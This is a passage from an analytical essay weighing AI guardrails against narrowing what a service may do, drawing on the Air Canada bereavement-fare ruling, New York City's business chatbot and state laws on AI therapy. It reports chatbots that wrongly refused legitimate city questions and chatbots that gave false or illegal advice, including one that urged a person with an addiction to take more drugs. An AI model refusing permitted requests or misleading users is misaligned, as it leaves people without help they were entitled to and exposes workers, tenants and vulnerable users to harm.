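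A guardrail is sufficient if its errors are tolerable. A shop whose guardrail blocks 99% of insults will upset a few customers. A guardrail may also be sufficient if the developer can replace the rule with one that software can check. A bank could replace "never mislead customers about fees" with "never state an amount that isn't in the fee table". The new rule still permits quoting a fee that applies to a different account, so the bank has to decide whether that matters.

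When neither option works, limiting the possible answers or actions, though not the topics, avoids most of the need to judge meaning.

### A narrower service that keeps most of the benefit

A restriction removes less value when users' needs are concentrated. If forty questions account for 80% of a bank's enquiries, a menu of forty answers keeps a lot of the value. A research assistant may be most valuable when someone asks a question nobody anticipated, so a similar menu would make it nearly useless. For such an assistant, a guardrail is usually the better choice, provided the harms are small or someone checks the results.

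A developer can estimate how useful a narrower service would be by counting how many past requests it could have answered. The count should give more weight to important requests, because losing even 1% of a bank's enquiries would matter if they were the ones about stolen cards.

Brooks expects control of this kind to decide which products succeed. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, first posted in March 2025, he predicts that developers will surround language models with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in". Most of these mechanisms don't exist yet, and he expects the "arms races" of the coming decade to be about them. In January 2026 he wrote, "More training doesn't make things better necessarily. Boxing things in does."

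Brooks's main example is coding assistants, which he calls a narrow field of use where companies have made real progress. The example supports specialisation, but "boxing in" may not be the only cause of that progress, since the underlying models have also improved and programmers can test code before using it. Brooks also uses the phrase broadly, to include source links in Google's Gemini and companies that sell guardrails. He is therefore arguing for more control around models, and only partly for limiting what people use them for.

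### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to a page that excluded claims after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid the full fare and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

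In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims ruling dated 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

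The harm was small, and the payment was meant to leave Moffatt as well off as correct information would have. No attacker was involved. It would take about 370 awards of this size in a year to offset a benefit of C$300,000. Restriction could still have been the better choice, because it would have cost almost nothing. The chatbot could have displayed the airline's own bereavement policy instead of summarizing it.

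A fence that limited the chatbot to a closed set of answers might not have helped, however. Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may already have been limited to prewritten answers, one of which was wrong.

The ruling also weakens the common practice of linking to the correct rule as a substitute for checking, because a company can't assume that customers will read the rule before they act. But this was one small claim, and the airline presented little evidence. It mentioned terms in its contract with passengers without supplying a copy, so another company with clear terms might get a different result.

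### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners with city rules. Two news organisations, The Markup and The City, tested it in 2024 and found that it advised businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and shops they could refuse cash. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with government housing vouchers. This advice put workers, customers and tenants at risk, though they took no part in the conversations and couldn't check them. The tests didn't establish how many businesses acted on the advice.

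In *New York City's AI chatbot*, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the city had kept the chatbot online. The city strengthened the warnings instead. The new text, quoted by the news site The City (2024), told visitors to double-check the answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal advice. Visitors therefore had to check the answers themselves, even though they had come because they didn't know the rules.

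The city also appeared to narrow the questions the chatbot would answer, and visitors now had to "ask an NYC government question only". That limit didn't address the main problem, since a question about tips concerns city rules and so falls within it. In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's subjects again by adding material from its general information service.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot also turned away legitimate questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance. It replied that its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics". The city's technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and 23 of them got no answer. The 48 weren't a random sample, so 23 out of 48 isn't an estimate of the chatbot's false block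 rate.

Small differences in wording changed whether the chatbot gave a useful answer. It gave none to a question about summer camps "for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when the auditors wrote "for 5 year old kid". It also refused a question about business waste, then answered the identical question in full. The auditors warned that this inconsistency may most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

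The technology office claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's responses were accurate. The auditors calculated accuracy as a share of all questions asked and got figures between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August but rated only 70 of the answers, and 50 of those ratings (71%) were negative. Unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, so that percentage may not hold for all users.

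In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among his budget savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was sending visitors to its ordinary website. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. If people had asked about 1,100 questions a month throughout its life, as they did in the summer of 2025, that would be about $19 per question before running costs, though traffic may have been heavier at other times.

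Withdrawing the chatbot probably deprived the public of little, because the portal that contained it mostly sent people to existing city websites. A set of approved answers about wages, tips and licences would have kept more of the benefit. A guardrail might have been enough if the city had compared each answer with the current rules and corrected the errors that journalists reported. But the auditors were still finding inconsistent answers more than a year after the first reports.

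### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois restricts the use of AI in therapy by law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the restrictions on 1 August 2025, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from IDFPR, the department that enforces them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, and may use treatment plans drafted by AI if they review and approve them. They may not let AI communicate with clients as a therapist would, make its own therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

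The strongest reason for the ban is how severe the harm can be. Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) reports that a therapist told Bob Morgan, the legislator who drafted the bill, about a chatbot that had advised a person with an addiction to take more drugs. Chatlani's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* describes testimony to the US Senate from parents whose children died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. The Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that families settled five lawsuits over such harms in January 2026. A settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, but the possible harm is irreversible.

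A guardrail's small chance of a miss adds up over many conversations with people in distress, just as it does over an attacker's repeated attempts. Nobody else normally reads the answers before the user acts on them. The Illinois law deals with this by allowing AI to draft material for a professional but not to treat the client directly.

Whether the ban covers a conversation depends on the conversation's meaning. The law defines therapeutic communication to include "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" for someone in distress, if it takes place in a clinical or professional setting. It exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The Daily Herald asks whether a company could comply just by adding a disclaimer to its website, and reports that enforcement will depend on complaints.

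A company whose only product is therapy can comply with a restriction on AI therapy without interpreting any messages. Ash Therapy, which markets its product as the first AI designed for therapy, now blocks users in Illinois, according to AEI, a think tank. Software can do this using a user's apparent location, although users can disguise it. The maker of a general assistant has a harder task, because a conversation about homework can turn into one about despair. To exclude therapy, the maker would need a classifier to recognise it, and the classifier would miss some therapy conversations and wrongly block other conversations.

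Other states rely more on guardrails. By 16 July 2026, fifteen states had passed laws specifically about chatbots, according to KESQ's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026). Many of these laws require companies to detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to crisis services. Such a detector would be enough only if it missed very few people at risk and those it identified then got help, and requiring companies to have one doesn't establish either.

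Colorado chose a narrower ban, in effect since 12 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*, AI may take part in therapeutic communication if the professional and the client are both present in real time. The law also exempts guided meditation, mood monitoring and similar tools that don't diagnose or treat mental disorders, as long as they clearly state that they can't replace clinical care. The law thus keeps some of the benefit of AI tools while banning the uses where failures are most severe.

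In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on 30 September 2026 that would have stopped companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots, according to Sheppard's *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026). He considered it too broad and invited a narrower version. Opponents had also argued that it would burden clinicians by making them review even routine AI activity.

States allow some medical uses of AI despite the risk of severe harm. The Legal 500 describes trial programmes in which states let AI support prescribing under defined human oversight, even though a prescribing mistake can kill. The case for allowing this depends on whether the overseer has time to check each prescription and does so.

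### What restriction costs

A blocked answer can cause harm if the user needed it. Amer and colleagues object to treating refusals as automatically safe, because a restriction may withhold a warning or a remedy. They imagine a research tool that suppresses the hypothesis needed to find a treatment, and a security tool that blocks an unfamiliar method of recognising a software flaw. They don't claim that any particular filter has done this.

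Suppose a guard must stop every forbidden output and also pass every permitted output whose absence could cause harm. If nobody can tell in advance which outputs those are, the guard has to pass all permitted ones, so it must separate permitted from forbidden outputs exactly. By the theorem, no such guard exists for an undecidable policy when the model can produce every string. But a service may only need to provide at least one answer that meets each important need, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The bank could show the number for reporting a stolen card under every reply, so a customer who gets the wrong text would still have the number.

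The expected-loss test can include this cost. Suppose the narrower service turns away 200,000 uses a year, and one in 10,000 of those would have prevented a $10,000 harm. Then 20 harms go unprevented, a loss of $200,000. Adding the $60,000 of lost benefit brings the restriction's cost to $260,000, still less than the $500,000 it prevents. If the rate were one in 4,000, the cost would be $560,000 and the restriction would do more harm than good. Few organisations know this rate, since users who get no answer rarely report what happened next.

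A restriction can also send people to a worse tool. If a share d of the excluded users switch to another service, and that service causes m times as much harm per user, the restriction reduces total harm only if

d × m < 1.

If 60% of them switch to a service that is twice as harmful, 50 harms become 60.

Many people already ask general chatbots about their mental health. In a March 2026 survey by KFF, a health-policy organisation, one in six US adults had asked an AI tool about their mental health or emotional wellbeing in the past year. Among adults under 30, the share was 28%. These figures are cited in a KESQ article from Wysa, which sells a mental-health chatbot and has an interest in how states regulate general ones. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace that bans like the one in Illinois don't address people who turn to ChatGPT or Character AI for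 support. DeGeurin makes a similar point in the headline of *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*.

The survey shows that an alternative is available and popular, but not that a ban caused anyone to switch to it, because it covers the whole country and doesn't compare Illinois before and after August 2025. Wright's and DeGeurin's statements are informed expectations, not measurements. The relative risk, m, is just as uncertain, since a general chatbot from a large company may handle a crisis better or worse than a small therapy app.

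The evidence on lost benefits is similarly thin. Supporters of AI therapy say it could let clinicians serve more patients, and Wright thinks rigorously tested tools with human monitoring could help meet a shortage of care. Ash's withdrawal means that people in Illinois lost access to a product, but it isn't evidence that the product was helping them. AEI points out that the governor also said the law would protect the jobs of mental-health workers, so its passage is weak evidence that legislators found the safety case sufficient by itself.

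A study could follow people in Illinois and in a similar state without a ban, starting before August 2025. It would record which tools they used, whether they saw a therapist and how often they had a crisis. A legislature could then use those figures to estimate d and m instead of guessing them.
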